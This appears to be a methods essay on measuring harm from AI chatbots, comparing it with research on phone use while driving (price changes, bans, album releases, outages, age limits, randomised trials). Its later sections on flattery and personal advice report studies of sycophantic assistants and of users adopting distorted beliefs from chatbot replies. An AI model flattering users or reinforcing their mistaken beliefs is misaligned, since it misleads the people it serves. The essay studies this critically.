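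The check was also far too small to confirm a rate of 0.076%. Even if the model had raised no false alarms in 50 ordinary conversations, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 6%, about 80 times the rate being checked. The researchers took the 50 from conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down, and deliberately included many that looked severe, so the sample did not represent ordinary use. In a better test, several people would read a few hundred of the flagged conversations, with the users' permission, and count how many deserved the label. They would also read a sample of the unflagged ones to estimate how many the model had missed.

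The screening step probably matters less. In a test on 5,000 conversations that users had rated, it wrongly discarded 12% of those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. If it did the same in the main sample, the 0.076% should be about 0.086%. But the screening model discarded 78% of the test conversations, compared with 93% of the main sample, so the two sets were quite different and its error rate may have been different too.

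Vulnerable users had more conversations with potential for disempowerment, as did users who were attached to Claude or treated it as an authority. This fits the idea that some people are at greater risk. But Opus 4.5 rated both these factors and the potential for disempowerment from the same transcript, so one strong impression could have raised both ratings. It might also overlook faults it shares with the other Claude models whose conversations it judged.

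The researchers also rated over 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 in which users had given thumbs-up or thumbs-down feedback. Potential for disempowerment became more common, with a sharp rise around June 2025, soon after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. The rise took several months, and its timing does not show that the new models caused it. More vulnerable people may have started giving feedback, or users may have become more willing to confide in Claude. Complaints about mistakes may also have become a smaller share of the feedback as models made fewer simple mistakes.

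Users gave a thumbs up to conversations with potential for disempowerment more often than to others. They were also unusually positive about conversations in which they appeared to have adopted a false belief. A company that looked for this kind of harm among its thumbs-down ratings would therefore miss much of it.

### From troubling conversations to harm

Sharma and colleagues distinguish conversations that could disempower a user from those that show signs of having done so. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a distorted belief and often acted on it, for instance by ending a relationship or confronting a supposed conspirator. In another 0.018%, users regretted something they had done on Claude's advice, such as sending a message that "wasn't me". Sharma and colleagues think these figures are probably underestimates, since many people who regret following advice never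 go back to tell the assistant.

Even these are not rates of harm caused by Claude. Someone who becomes convinced that relatives are spying on them might have reached the same conclusion alone or on an internet forum, and someone who regrets a message Claude wrote might have sent an angrier one without it. The number of users in distress is an even poorer measure of such harm. OpenAI notes that mental health symptoms occur in every society, so a product with hundreds of millions of users will have many who were already ill.

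Estimating the harm from bad replies takes follow-up and a comparison group, because conversation logs show only the replies. Suppose 100,000 people tell an assistant that they are thinking of suicide. It replies badly to 20,000 and well to the other 80,000. Over the next month, 240 people in the first group (1.2%) and 800 in the second (1.0%) go to hospital after harming themselves. If the groups are otherwise alike, the bad replies caused about 40 of the 240 hospital visits.

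The choice of comparison group matters as much here as it did for drivers. Suppose that 0.02% of users who ask only about recipes and spreadsheets go to hospital for self-harm in a month. If they were the comparison group, bad replies would appear to cause 236 of the 240 visits. This would repeat the mistake of comparing a texting teenager with an alert middle-aged driver on an empty road.

Control conversations should therefore come from people who were in a similar state before the assistant replied. For each bad reply, researchers could look for several good replies to users of similar age who had raised the same problem at a similar time of day and in equally bleak words. They should match only on messages sent before the reply. If a bad reply makes someone more hopeless, their next message will be bleaker, and matching on it would hide part of the harm, just as matching on speed can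 hide part of the effect of texting.

Researchers also need to follow some users whose conversations looked harmless. A classifier designed to detect delusions, despair or dependence would not flag a reply saying that a pain is probably muscular, the kind of reply that led to the extra hospital admissions in the invented town. It might also miss a problem that develops over several conversations. Sharma and colleagues could examine only one conversation at a time, and they recommend interviewing users, analysing several conversations from the same person and running randomised trials.

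Even good matching would miss some differences between users. Two people can write the same sentence at the same hour while one is drunk and alone and the other has a friend in the next room. If the drunk user is also more likely to steer the assistant towards a bad reply, the study will attribute some of the harm caused by drinking to the reply.

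## Using changes in exposure that people did not choose

Unrecorded differences between users matter much less in a natural experiment, because exposure changes for a reason unrelated to those differences, such as a price rule or a service failure. For example, a stressed driver may make more calls, but a drop in call prices at nine in the evening is unrelated to her stress.

The change must shift exposure by a measurable amount and must not affect the outcome in any other way. Researchers then estimate how much exposure and the outcome each changed, and use both estimates to work out how much harm each exposure does.

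### Cheap calls after 9 pm

Bhargava and Pathania studied crashes using a drop in the price of mobile calls at 9 pm on weekdays. From 2002 to 2005, about 55% of American mobile subscribers had plans that made weekday calls cheap or free from that hour. Before 9 pm, subscribers who had used up their monthly allowance typically paid 35 to 45 cents a minute. In a 2006 survey, 44% of users reported delaying calls to avoid the higher rate.

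The researchers first checked that drivers responded to the 9 pm price drop. A phone company gave them records of calls over 11 days in 2005 from an area just outside a Californian city centre. They used only calls that had switched from one phone mast to another, which usually takes about two miles of travel, so the callers were almost certainly in vehicles. From Monday to Thursday, the number of calls per vehicle on the road jumped by 7.2% at 9 pm. On weekends, when calls were cheap all day, there was no clear jump at that time.

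Traffic thins out during the evening, so comparing crashes in the hours before and after 9 pm would not be enough. Police also round crash times. About 11% of crash reports give a time exactly on the hour, so some crashes from just before 9 pm count as later ones. Bhargava and Pathania dealt with both problems with difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change that would have happened anyway. They estimated that change from 1995 to 1998 data, when 9 pm plans did not yet exist and few drivers used phones.

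Suppose that in the 1990s there were 1,000 crashes in the hour before 9 pm and 900 in the hour after. If the later period had 1,100 crashes in the hour before, an analyst would expect 990 in the hour after. A count of 1,005 would mean that cheap calls had added about 1.5% to crashes in that hour.

The method assumes that, without cheap calls, crashes at 9 pm would have changed by the same percentage in both periods. Bhargava and Pathania tested parts of this assumption. Californian traffic counters showed no new shift in traffic at 9 pm. They also ran placebo tests, repeating the analysis for times when the price of a call stayed the same, and found no significant change in crashes at 8 pm, at 10 pm or on weekend evenings.

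The main analysis covered about 8 million crashes in nine states. Relative to the 1990s, crashes after 9 pm fell by 0.6%, and the upper end of the 95% interval was a rise of 0.97%.

### From a limit on crashes to a limit on risk

Crashes rose by at most 0.97%, but the number of drivers on the phone also rose only slightly. If 7.8% of drivers were on the phone before 9 pm, a 7.2% increase brought the share to about 8.4%, so phone use was unchanged for almost all drivers.

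Let b be the share of drivers on the phone before 9 pm, c the proportional rise in calling, and x the relative risk of a crash during a call. By the dilution formula, crashes before 9 pm are proportional to 1 + b(x − 1), and the additional calls add bc(x − 1). The proportional rise in crashes is therefore:

u = bc(x − 1) ÷ (1 + b(x − 1))

Solving for the relative risk gives:

x = 1 + u ÷ (b(c − u))

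With u at its upper limit of 0.0097, x is 1 + 0.0097 ÷ (0.078 × 0.0623), or 3.0. The answer depends on both figures for calling:

| Rise in calling at 9 pm | Upper limit if 6% of drivers were on the phone | If 7.8% were | If 9% were |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.2% | 4.8 | 3.9 | 3.5 |
| 7.2% | 3.6 | 3.0 | 2.7 |
| 9.2% | 3.0 | 2.5 | 2.3 |

The 7.8% figure comes from a daytime roadside survey. If the true share at 9 pm was below about 4.7%, the study could not rule out the Toronto estimate of 4.3. Bhargava and Pathania think 7.8% is more likely to be too low than too high, because calls per vehicle in their phone data were over a third higher between 8 and 9 pm than during the day. The rise in calling is less certain because some of the callers were passengers, who may have responded more strongly to the price. In the most pessimistic case Bhargava and Pathania considered, drivers' calls rose by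 only 5.4%, which would put the upper limit at about 3.8.

The study also had little statistical power, despite its 8 million crashes. A relative risk of 4.3 would have raised crashes at 9 pm by 1.5%, and a relative risk of 2 would have raised them by 0.5%. The standard error was 0.8%, so the study had almost no chance of detecting a doubled risk and slightly less than an even chance of detecting a fourfold one. It excluded 4.3 only because the estimate was below zero. If the estimate had been exactly zero, the upper limit on the relative risk would have been about 4.6. Taken literally, the estimated fall of 0.6% would mean that drivers on the phone hardly ever crashed, so chance or a small bias must have lowered the estimate.

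This is a reason not to treat 3.0 as a firm upper limit, though it doesn't make the interval invalid. The interval also leaves out the uncertainty about how many drivers were on the phone. The Toronto study's interval started at 3.0, so a small error in the calling rate would be enough to make the two intervals overlap.

Bhargava and Pathania add that their result applies to the additional calls people made at around 9 pm from Monday to Thursday. Economists call this a local average treatment effect, because it describes only the people and occasions that the change affected. People who can wait for the cheap rate may be phoning for a relaxed chat, and may be less distracted than people who call about an urgent problem whatever the price. Calls were about as long after the threshold as before it, which is weak evidence that the two groups of calls were similar. The study could not separate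 hand-held from hands-free calls, and drivers may have compensated for the distraction by driving more carefully. The study's limit is at least compatible with estimates of the risk of talking on the phone from studies that used cameras in cars, which ranged from about 1.2 to 2.2.

### Bans on hand-held phones

A ban should be a larger natural experiment than a price change, because it applies all day and stays in force. Researchers usually study bans with an interrupted time series, in which they fit the trend before the law, extend it past the starting date and compare it with what happened. If a state's monthly count of fatal crashes was falling by one each month and stood at 100 when the ban began, they would expect 94 six months later. A count of 88 would suggest that the ban had prevented six crashes that month.

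The method counts the effects of anything else that changed at the same time as effects of the law. New York's ban came into force in November 2001, and fatal crashes fell. But traffic had also dropped after the attacks of 11 September, and drivers did not face binding fines until March 2002. Bhargava and Pathania attribute at least part of the fall to the reduced traffic. Comparing New York with other states would account for nationwide changes, but the attacks affected New York more than most places. Legislators also choose when to act, and if they pass a ban after an unusually bad year, crashes will probably fall the next year even if the ban has no effect.

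Studies of the American bans have produced conflicting results. Kolko's comparison of states found that the bans significantly reduced fatal crashes. Bhargava and Pathania examined New York, New Jersey, Connecticut, Chicago and Washington, DC, and found no significant reduction in either the short or the long run. They also describe a 2009 study by the Highway Loss Data Institute, which compared insurance claims for new vehicles in four places that had bans with claims in nearby areas. None of its ten analyses found a significant fall in claims. A later review, *Effects of drivers' cell phone use on traffic safety* (Yazdani, Azami-Aghdash and colleagues, 2019), covered 80 studies from 2001 to 2018 and found that the effect of hand-held bans varied between countries.

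We should expect mixed results even if holding a phone is dangerous. About 6% of American drivers were holding a phone at any moment in 2005. Suppose that holding a phone doubles the risk of a crash, that a ban halves hand-held use, and that half of the drivers who put down their phones switch to equally risky hands-free calls. The ban then lowers the share of drivers exposed to the added risk by 1.5 percentage points, and crashes fall by about 1.4%. A state with 1,200 fatal crashes a year would have 17 fewer, while chance alone moves the count by about 35. Some studies of single states will find a fall by luck, and others a rise.

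A failed ban therefore says little about whether phones are dangerous unless somebody also measured how many drivers put them down.

### Album releases and traffic deaths

The newest natural experiment on phones found a far larger effect. Patel, Worsham and colleagues (2026), in *Smartphones, Online Music Streaming, and Traffic Fatalities*, studied the release dates of the ten albums with the most first-day streams on Spotify between 2017 and 2022. They reasoned that many more people would handle their phones at the wheel on those days to find the new music. Record companies choose the dates, so the dates should be unrelated to drivers' moods or road conditions.

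The study compared each release day with the ten days before and after it, adjusting for the day of the week. Spotify streams rose 43% on release days, from 86.1 million to 123.3 million. US traffic deaths rose 15.1%, from 120.9 to 139.1 per day, an increase of 18.2 deaths (95% interval 4.8 to 31.7).

These two percentages are hard to reconcile. Suppose streaming music causes a share s of US traffic deaths on an ordinary day, and that these deaths rise in proportion to streaming. A 43% rise in streaming then raises total deaths by 0.43 × s. For total deaths to rise by 15.1%, s has to be 0.151 ÷ 0.43, or 35%, which is about 42 deaths a day. Even at the lower end of the interval, s would be 9%.

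The assumption of proportionality could be wrong, because dangerous phone handling may increase much more than streaming does. Drivers have to find a new album, whereas a familiar playlist needs little attention. If dangerous handling tripled on release days, it would have to cause only 7.5% of deaths on an ordinary day to explain the reported increase. That is still high compared with the insurance institute's estimates, which imply that all phone handling adds about 2.2% to deaths. On those estimates, the share of drivers handling a phone at any moment would have to rise from 3.4% to about 27% on a release day to produce the same increase.

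To check whether the increase could be due to chance, Patel and colleagues repeated the analysis with random dates, random Fridays and the nearest matching weekdays in other years, according to The Autopian's *Researchers Have Found That Fatal Crashes Spike When A Big New Album*. Fridays matter because record companies release most albums then, and traffic on Fridays differs from other days. Leistner, in *Major album releases linked to 15% rise in traffic deaths, study finds*, reports that the increase remained when the researchers used only Fridays, and that most of the random dates produced a smaller one. They found no increase on the same calendar dates in years without a major release, according to Planetizen's *Traffic deaths rise by 15% on major album release days*. The increase was larger among young drivers, people driving alone and cars with built-in screens, and among crashes that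 did not involve alcohol. This fits distraction by phones, though it would also fit young people driving more on those days.

Placebo dates show how often a random date would produce such a large increase, but they do not account for other ideas the researchers tried. In Freakonomics Radio's *Do Taylor Swift and Bad Bunny Have Blood on Their Hands?* (2026), Patel said that the group tests many ideas and that few work out. Anupam Jena, the senior researcher, said, for example, that they had looked for an increase in traffic deaths when phones sound a loud alert about a missing child and found none. Nobody outside the group knows how many ideas it tried. The album result has a p-value of 0.01, which means that chance alone would produce a difference this large about once in a hundred attempts. If a group tests 50 ideas and none of the effects is real, it has about a 40% chance of at least one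 result that strong.

The best protection against this is to test the idea on albums that were not used to find it. Gaurav Sood did so after an earlier version of the study appeared in February 2026, and the blog Statistical Modeling, Causal Inference, and Social Science quotes the results in *Did Taylor Swift kill a bunch of people?* (2026). Sood reproduced the original increase, estimating it at 22.8 deaths per release day with a model that predicts each day's deaths from days without a release. For seven later albums, the average increase was 1.4 deaths. One of the seven, SZA's *SOS*, actually came out in December 2022, and leaving it out lowers the average to 0.1. Taylor Swift's *The Tortured Poets Department* had 313 million first-day streams, the most of any album, and deaths that day were about two below the prediction.

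If Sood's standard error for the original albums is scaled up for a sample of only seven days, the interval around 1.4 runs from about −10 to 13. This excludes the published estimate of 18.2 but not an effect of five or ten deaths, which would still matter.

Sood also notes that deaths did not increase with the number of streams, but a single day's count varies by at least 11 through chance, so ten albums could easily be too few to show a real relationship. Another criticism is that *Her Loss* by Drake and 21 Savage accounted for 34% of the total increase. Without it, the other nine albums would still average about 13 extra deaths, and epocrates' *Popular album releases tied to spike in traffic deaths* (2026) reports that deaths were higher for nine of the ten releases. Sood also objects that the comparison days include days after the release, when people may still be playing the album. That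 would make the original method underestimate the effect, so it cannot explain a false positive.

A producer at Freakonomics Radio had already used an AI coding tool to extend the analysis through 2023. Jena replied that the original findings could be reproduced, but that with the additional year "the effect goes away", according to the programme's transcript. In the programme's milder summary, the effect shrinks in 2023, when release dates were close together. This clustering puts one album's release day among another's comparison days, which could hide an increase. It should matter less for Sood's estimate, because that model is fitted only to days without a major release. The version that a medical journal published in August 2026 still covers only 2017 to 2022.

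More people died on those ten days than on the days around them, but the pattern failed to hold for later albums, so it is doubtful that the releases were the reason. Even if they were, phone handling might not be the cause. Jena suggests in Harvard Gazette's *Can’t wait to listen?* that excitement or louder music could also distract drivers. A natural experiment with a surprising result needs a test on new events and a check that the size of the effect is possible. Calculating the 35% takes one line and only the two published percentages.

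### When an assistant goes down

An outage cuts off an assistant's users at a time they did not choose. If long conversations trigger crises within hours, emergency visits for self-harm should fall during the outage and return to normal afterwards. Comparing these periods could separate the assistant's effect from the effect of distress, because distressed people lose access along with everyone else.

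Researchers studying an outage should first measure how much total use of AI assistants falls. For this they need usage counts for all the main assistants during the outage. A company's announcement that its service was down is not enough, because the outage may have affected only some users, and some of those will have opened a rival assistant.

The effect on national totals would usually be tiny. Suppose 1% of people at any moment have had a long conversation in the past few hours, and that this doubles their risk of an emergency visit. The population's risk is then 0.99 + 0.01 × 2, or 1.01 times what it would be without assistants. An outage that cuts use by 80% reduces the exposed share to 0.2% and the population's risk to 1.002. Emergency visits fall by 0.008 ÷ 1.01, or about 0.8%. If half the people who lost access switched to another assistant, the fall would be about 0.4%.

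A country with 1,200 emergency visits for self-harm a day has about 300 in six hours. A six-hour outage would prevent two or three visits, but the count typically varies by about 17 by chance. Reaching 80% power would take more than 400 such outages, covering about 125,000 expected visits, even if researchers knew exactly how many visits to expect. A report that "emergency visits did not change during the outage" would therefore provide almost no evidence of safety.

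Linked usage and hospital records would again make the effect much easier to detect. Suppose researchers could identify accounts that were usually active at that hour of the week, and that 30% of their owners would have been exposed had the service been working. Visits among these people would fall by 18%, and about 230 expected visits would be enough to detect the drop. Researchers would still have to pool many outages to reach that number, because few people in such a group harm themselves in any six-hour period.

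Outages are more likely when demand is high, so researchers should compare an outage with the same hours in other weeks, and with places where the service stayed up. Some outages will be unusable because other services fail at the same time. If a fault at a cloud company takes down an assistant along with social networks and a clinic's booking system, researchers cannot tell which loss changed the number of emergency visits.

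A rise in visits would also be hard to interpret, because the assistant might normally calm people down, or losing it without warning might itself be distressing. And a short outage can't test slow harms, because someone who has become dependent on an assistant over six months is still dependent when it fails for an afternoon.

### National blocks and staggered launches

A block that lasts for weeks gives slower effects time to appear. In spring 2023, OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from Italy for about four weeks after the country's data protection authority objected to it. Neighbouring countries kept access, so researchers could compare the change in Italy with the change elsewhere. Far fewer people used ChatGPT then than now, and people in Italy could still reach it by disguising their location.

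Some invented figures show how to use a block to estimate the harm from an assistant. Suppose a block reduces the share of patients with a worrying symptom who ask an assistant about it from 20% to 8%, and the share who see a doctor within two days rises from 60% to 61.5%. In a neighbouring country with no block, the share who see a doctor within two days rises from 58% to 58.9%, perhaps because the flu season has ended and appointments are easier to get. Subtracting the neighbour's rise of 0.9 percentage points from 1.5 leaves 0.6 points as the effect of the block. Only 12 in every 100 patients stopped asking an assistant because of the block, so asking had made those patients 0.6 ÷ 0.12, or 5 percentage points, less likely to see a doctor within two days.

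This is another local effect. It leaves out the 8% who got around the block, and they may be the people who rely on assistants most. It is also less certain than one would expect from the number of patients, because the comparison rests on only two countries. A doctors' strike in one of them could easily shift the figures by 0.6 points. Researchers should add more countries without a block and check how often the gap between two of them changes by that much anyway.

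Companies often launch a product in some countries before others, which allows a similar comparison without a ban. But the order is rarely arbitrary. A company may start where demand is strongest or the rules are loosest, and those places may already have been changing in other ways.

Staggered launches can also mislead when a harm grows over time. Suppose a company launches a voice companion in one country in January and in a second country in July, and each month of availability adds one emergency visit per 100,000 people. Between July and the end of the year, visits rise by six per 100,000 in both countries. An analyst who compares the two would conclude that the second launch had no effect. The analyst has to compare the second country with one that does not yet have the product.

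### Model changes and age limits

When a company replaces its model, users keep talking to the assistant but get different replies. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT with GPT-5, then restored the older model to paying users within days after many of them complained. The first few days are the most useful for research because people had not chosen their model. Afterwards, the paying users most attached to GPT-4o could go back to it, so a comparison between users of the two models would again confuse the model's effects with differences between the people who preferred each one.

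Researchers need to measure how much the replies changed before they look at outcomes. In the earlier invented example of 100,000 people with suicidal thoughts, bad replies caused 40 of the 1,040 hospital visits in a month. If an update cut bad replies by 65%, as OpenAI estimated for one update to GPT-5, it would prevent 26 visits, or 2.5%. A monthly count of 1,040 varies by about 32 by chance, so a company would have to follow many more users, or wait many months, to see whether the update had prevented any injuries.

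Withdrawing a model can itself cause harm. If emergency visits rose after a withdrawal, one reason might be users' grief at losing the model. The rise would not show that the model had been protecting them, or that they would have been worse off if they had never used it.

An age limit changes exposure for longer. Character.AI stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots in November 2025. Researchers could compare people just below the limit with people just above it, a method called regression discontinuity. Someone aged 17 years and 11 months is normally very similar to someone who has just turned 18. But other things also change at 18. In some countries people can buy alcohol, and many patients move from children's to adult mental health services. To account for these changes, researchers can do what Bhargava and Pathania did for 9 pm and compare the jump in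 outcomes at the threshold with the jump in years before the rule existed.

Teenagers can also lie about their age. Suppose that 30% of 17-year-olds used such a chatbot and that use doubled their risk of an emergency visit. A limit that everyone obeyed would cut visits in this age group by 23%. If the limit only reduced use to 20%, visits would fall by 8%. A researcher who assumed that everyone obeyed the limit, instead of measuring use, would underestimate the harm by about two thirds.

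The age limit is also more useful for studying some harms than others. A 17-year-old regains access within a year, and a dependence that took longer to develop may not fade in that time. Fourteen-year-olds go without access for up to four years, but they are not similar enough to 18-year-olds for a close comparison.

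## Randomising access to an assistant or the way it behaves

Natural experiments depend on somebody else changing the exposure, whereas in a randomised trial researchers assign it at random, so that the groups are otherwise alike on average. Experimenters have had people talk on the phone while driving on public roads, but they can test more dangerous situations in a driving simulator, where a crash hurts nobody.

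### Why drivers did worse in simulators than on the road

In *Talking on the Phone While Driving*, Boboc, Voinea and colleagues (2022) reviewed 83 simulator studies with 4,254 participants and concluded that talking on the phone makes people drive worse. In an NHTSA simulator study, drivers on a call took 0.3 to 0.4 seconds longer to respond when the car ahead changed speed. Bhargava and Pathania report that other simulator research found calls impair driving by a factor of three to four, whether or not the phone is hands-free. In an experiment cited by *Drivers' Braking Behavior Affected by Cognitive Distractions*, phone conversations affected speed control and responses to traffic signals more than a blood alcohol level of 80 mg per 100 ml did.

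Studies with cameras in cars, by contrast, put the relative risk of talking on a hand-held phone not far above 1. *Protective or Not?* (Carsten and Merat, 2015) reports that these studies have generally found lower risk during hands-free conversations than during ordinary driving.

These findings can both be right, because a slower reaction causes a crash only if the driver has left too little room for it. At 100 km/h, a car travels 11 metres in 0.4 seconds, so a driver who drops back 11 metres before answering the phone can react 0.4 seconds later and still have about as much time to stop. The evidence that drivers compensate for phone use is mixed. Bhargava and Pathania cite an analysis of 33 studies that found drivers on the phone slowed down, but not appreciably, and an observational study in which they sped up. On the New Jersey Turnpike, phone use was 20% less common at very high speeds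 than at moderate ones. Compensation also has limits. Automotive Fleet reports that drivers tend to slow down when dialling, yet dialling was among the most dangerous phone tasks in the camera studies.

A second explanation is risk substitution, in which a call replaces something else that is also risky. Automotive Fleet reports that drivers who were off the phone tended to talk more with passengers and to eat, drink and smoke more. A simulator study that compares a call with undisturbed driving leaves out these alternatives. It may also miss a benefit, because a call might keep a bored or tired driver alert, as Bhargava and Pathania suggest. Their suggestion is plausible, and fatigue played a part in 20% of the crashes in the 100-car study, but they have no direct evidence for it.

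The task may also be artificial. In a simulator, the experimenter usually decides when the call comes, and the participant knows that a mistake will not hurt anyone. Participants may also need practice, though Cooper and Strayer, in *Effects of Simulator Practice and Real-World Experience on Cell-Phone–Related Driver Distraction*, call the evidence on this ambiguous. In one experiment, 96 minutes of practice over five days removed the impairment, while another found no improvement on any measure of driving. The most direct evidence that the setting matters is a study, cited by Bhargava and Pathania, of phone use both in experiments and on the road. Driving got significantly worse only in the experiments.

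Risk substitution has the strongest support of the three explanations because researchers have observed drivers doing it, but none of the three has been shown to explain the whole gap.

Experiments with assistants can mislead in the same ways. Someone who discusses a family quarrel with a chatbot in a study may become more convinced that they are right. At home, they might show the reply to a sister before acting on it. So researchers need to measure what people do in the following weeks as well as how they feel when the chat ends.

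### What each kind of trial estimates

| What researchers assign | What the comparison estimates | Common problem |
|---|---|---|
| Access to an assistant, or no access | The effect of having the assistant instead of the usual alternatives | People without access use another assistant |
| One way of behaving or another, such as flattering or neutral | The effect of that behaviour on people who use an assistant anyway | The alternative behaviour is unrealistic |
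| Encouragement to use an assistant or give it up | The effect of the encouragement and, with further assumptions, of use among those it persuaded | Most people ignore it |
| A new feature for everyone except a random few (a holdback) | The effect of the feature on the product's real users | Few people use the feature |

When a trial randomises access to an assistant, participants know whether they have it, so people who expect a chatbot to help them may report that it did. This is less of a problem when a trial randomises how the assistant behaves, because participants need not know which version they have.

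Non-compliance shrinks the difference between groups. Suppose that using an assistant lowers pupils' exam scores by 10 points. In a trial, 80% of the pupils given access use it, and 30% of the others use one on their own phones. The average scores then differ by (0.8 − 0.3) × 10, or 5 points, which is the effect of assignment. Dividing this by the difference in use, 0.5, recovers the 10-point effect on pupils whose use depended on the assignment. The division is valid only if assignment affects scores solely by changing whether pupils use an assistant, and if no pupil would use an assistant if not given access but avoid it if given access.

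Comparing pupils by whether they used the assistant, rather than by the group they were assigned to, undoes the randomisation, because pupils who ignore their assignment may differ from those who follow it. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends monitoring AI use in every group and fixing the model version for the length of the trial.

Encouraging people to use an assistant is gentler than imposing a rule, but it makes for a much weaker trial. If a free subscription raises the share of people who use an assistant from 40% to 60%, the average difference in outcomes between the groups is only a fifth of the effect of use, so the trial needs 25 times as many people as one in which everybody complied. Any payment should go to both groups, since money can improve people's mood by itself.

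Interference between participants can make a trial's estimate of an effect too small or too large. Pupils with an assistant may pass its answers to friends without one, which narrows the gap between the two groups, while competition widens it. Suppose 100 people apply for 10 job interviews, and a random half get an assistant to improve their applications. If that half wins 7 of the 10 interviews, the success rate is 14% with the assistant and 6% without it. Giving everyone the assistant would leave the rate at 10%, because there are still only 10 interviews.

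A holdback is the only one of these designs likely to be big enough to detect changes in rare injuries. Suppose a company with a billion users keeps 1%, or 10 million people, on the old version for a year. If 12 in every 100,000 people have a severe poisoning each year, the held-back group will have about 1,200. That gives 80% power to detect a difference of about 8% between the groups. However, if only a tenth of users encounter the new feature, and it raises their risk by 30%, the groups will differ by just 3%.

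The company can avoid this problem by recording, in both groups, who reached the point in a conversation where the feature would have appeared, and comparing only those people. The held-back group shrinks to a million people with 120 poisonings, but the expected difference is now 30%, and the comparison can detect a difference as small as about 26%. The company would still have to link its users to hospital records, as in any other study of injuries.

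### Loneliness and emotional support

The best-known trial of chatbots and loneliness came from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, with a final sample of 981 participants. They randomly assigned both the form of the chatbot (text, neutral voice or engaging voice) and the topic (personal, non-personal or free choice). On average, participants became slightly less lonely over the four weeks but also socialised less with other people. Because every group used a chatbot, either change could have come from the season or the holidays, as Fang and colleagues acknowledge.

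The best-known finding is that heavier users ended the month lonelier and more dependent on the chatbot. The researchers did not assign how long people talked, so this is only a correlation. They adjusted for loneliness at the start, but someone whose month went badly may have grown lonelier and turned to ChatGPT more. The average participant used it for only 5.3 minutes a day, so the trial also provides little evidence about people who talk to a chatbot for hours.

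Some of its randomised comparisons are also hard to interpret. Voice users were less lonely than text users by 0.03 to 0.04 points on a scale from 1 to 4, after adjusting for time spent chatting. But the form of the chatbot affected how long people chatted, which was 4.4 minutes a day with text and 6.2 with the engaging voice. The adjustment therefore compares typical voice users with unusually keen text users, and those groups may differ in ways that randomisation would otherwise have balanced. The unadjusted difference between the assigned groups would be a safer estimate.

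Other trials have found benefits. Tappin describes a 2025 trial of Therabot, a chatbot that experts had adapted for mental health treatment, in people with symptoms of depression, anxiety or an eating disorder. After four weeks, all three kinds of symptoms had improved more among Therabot's users than among people on a waiting list. Some of that difference may be due to the waiting list, because having to wait for treatment can make people feel worse. In another experiment that Tappin cites, people assigned to talk to GPT-4 every day for a week were less lonely on most days than people who carried on as usual.

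An assistant can also benefit people by preventing a decline. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) describes a six-week trial of Flourish, a well-being app with an AI coach, among American college students. The researchers aimed to distinguish gains in well-being from protection against a decline. Without a comparison group, an app that kept students' mood steady through a stressful term would seem to have had no effect.

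By contrast, Zhao and colleagues ran a trial in which they paid regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants, and found that two weeks of abstaining reduced loneliness a little. These results don't necessarily conflict, because adding a chatbot to a lonely person's week is a different intervention from taking one away from an established user, and the alternatives to using the chatbot differ too.

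### Personal advice

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial run for the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems. The researchers assigned 2,302 British adults to a 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked about hobbies. About 95% of participants returned two to three weeks later.

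At follow-up, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem reported following the chatbot's advice, compared with 59.5% of the control group, who had received advice about their hobbies. People who had discussed a problem felt slightly worse than the control group immediately afterwards. By follow-up, the difference on a combined well-being score was −0.02, with a 95% interval from −0.07 to 0.04.

This is good evidence that one ordinary conversation about a problem has little lasting effect on average well-being, relative to a chat about hobbies. It can't show whether either conversation was better than none. The trial is much less informative about harm to a minority. In every group, about 6% to 8% of participants developed noticeably worse symptoms of depression or anxiety. But only about a ninth of the participants were in the control group, so the margin of error on that comparison is roughly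 3.5 percentage points. The trial could easily have missed a real increase from 7% to 10%.

In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind tested whether advice has a stronger effect when the assistant has personal information about the user. They had 992 people talk to an assistant about relationships every day for five days. In one group the assistant had access to earlier conversations, in another it had a profile of the user based on a survey, and in the third it had no personal information. Just under 10% of those who began dropped out, at similar rates in each group.

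Most of the results were null. Personalisation made no detectable difference to how close people felt to the assistant, how much they regretted sharing information or how many impossible suggestions they accepted. Feelings of closeness rose by similar amounts in all three groups, which Akbulut and colleagues attribute to repeated exposure. This is reasonable, but the randomisation doesn't support it, because every participant had an assistant. People may also change their answers when they fill in the same questionnaire five days running. More worryingly, participants in two of the groups became less comfortable asking other people for advice, but the same caution applies.

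It is hard to change only one thing about an assistant. After the first session, people in the memory group were about a third of a standard deviation less inclined to take the assistant's advice than the control group, even though their assistant had nothing to remember yet. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the cause may have been that assistant's instructions for personalising replies, which the control version lacked.

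### Flattery

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, the *Science* study that Tappin criticises, found in experiments that talking to a flattering AI about a conflict reduced people's willingness to repair it. This may be partly because the flattering AI mentioned the other person and their point of view less often. Participants also trusted it more and were more likely to want to use it again. But Tappin points out that in one experiment, the researchers had told the comparison AI to regard the user's actions as unreasonable and morally unacceptable. Condemnation by that AI, rather than flattery, may therefore explain part of the difference.

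*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) used a fairer comparator, an AI that presented several perspectives without taking sides. In the three-week trial, 1,364 American adults either had twelve sessions discussing personal dilemmas with a flattering, neutral or challenging AI, or had no assigned AI. The researchers chose dilemmas in which agreeing with the user could do damage, such as whether to end a friendship.

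By the end, people with the flattering AI were less satisfied with their social lives than people with the neutral one (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale). They were also almost as inclined to seek advice from the AI as from friends and family. They did not spend less time with others, feel less understood by them or become less intellectually humble. In a separate experiment with 1,099 people, those who had a single conversation with the flattering AI did not blame the other person more than those who had one with the neutral AI. This null result strengthens the suspicion that the choice of comparator affected the earlier study's result.

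About 16% of the participants with an AI did not complete every session, but dropout is unlikely to explain the difference in satisfaction. If the flattering and neutral groups lost people at the same rate, those who left the flattering group would have to be about one point (roughly one standard deviation) more satisfied than those who left the neutral group to cancel out the difference.

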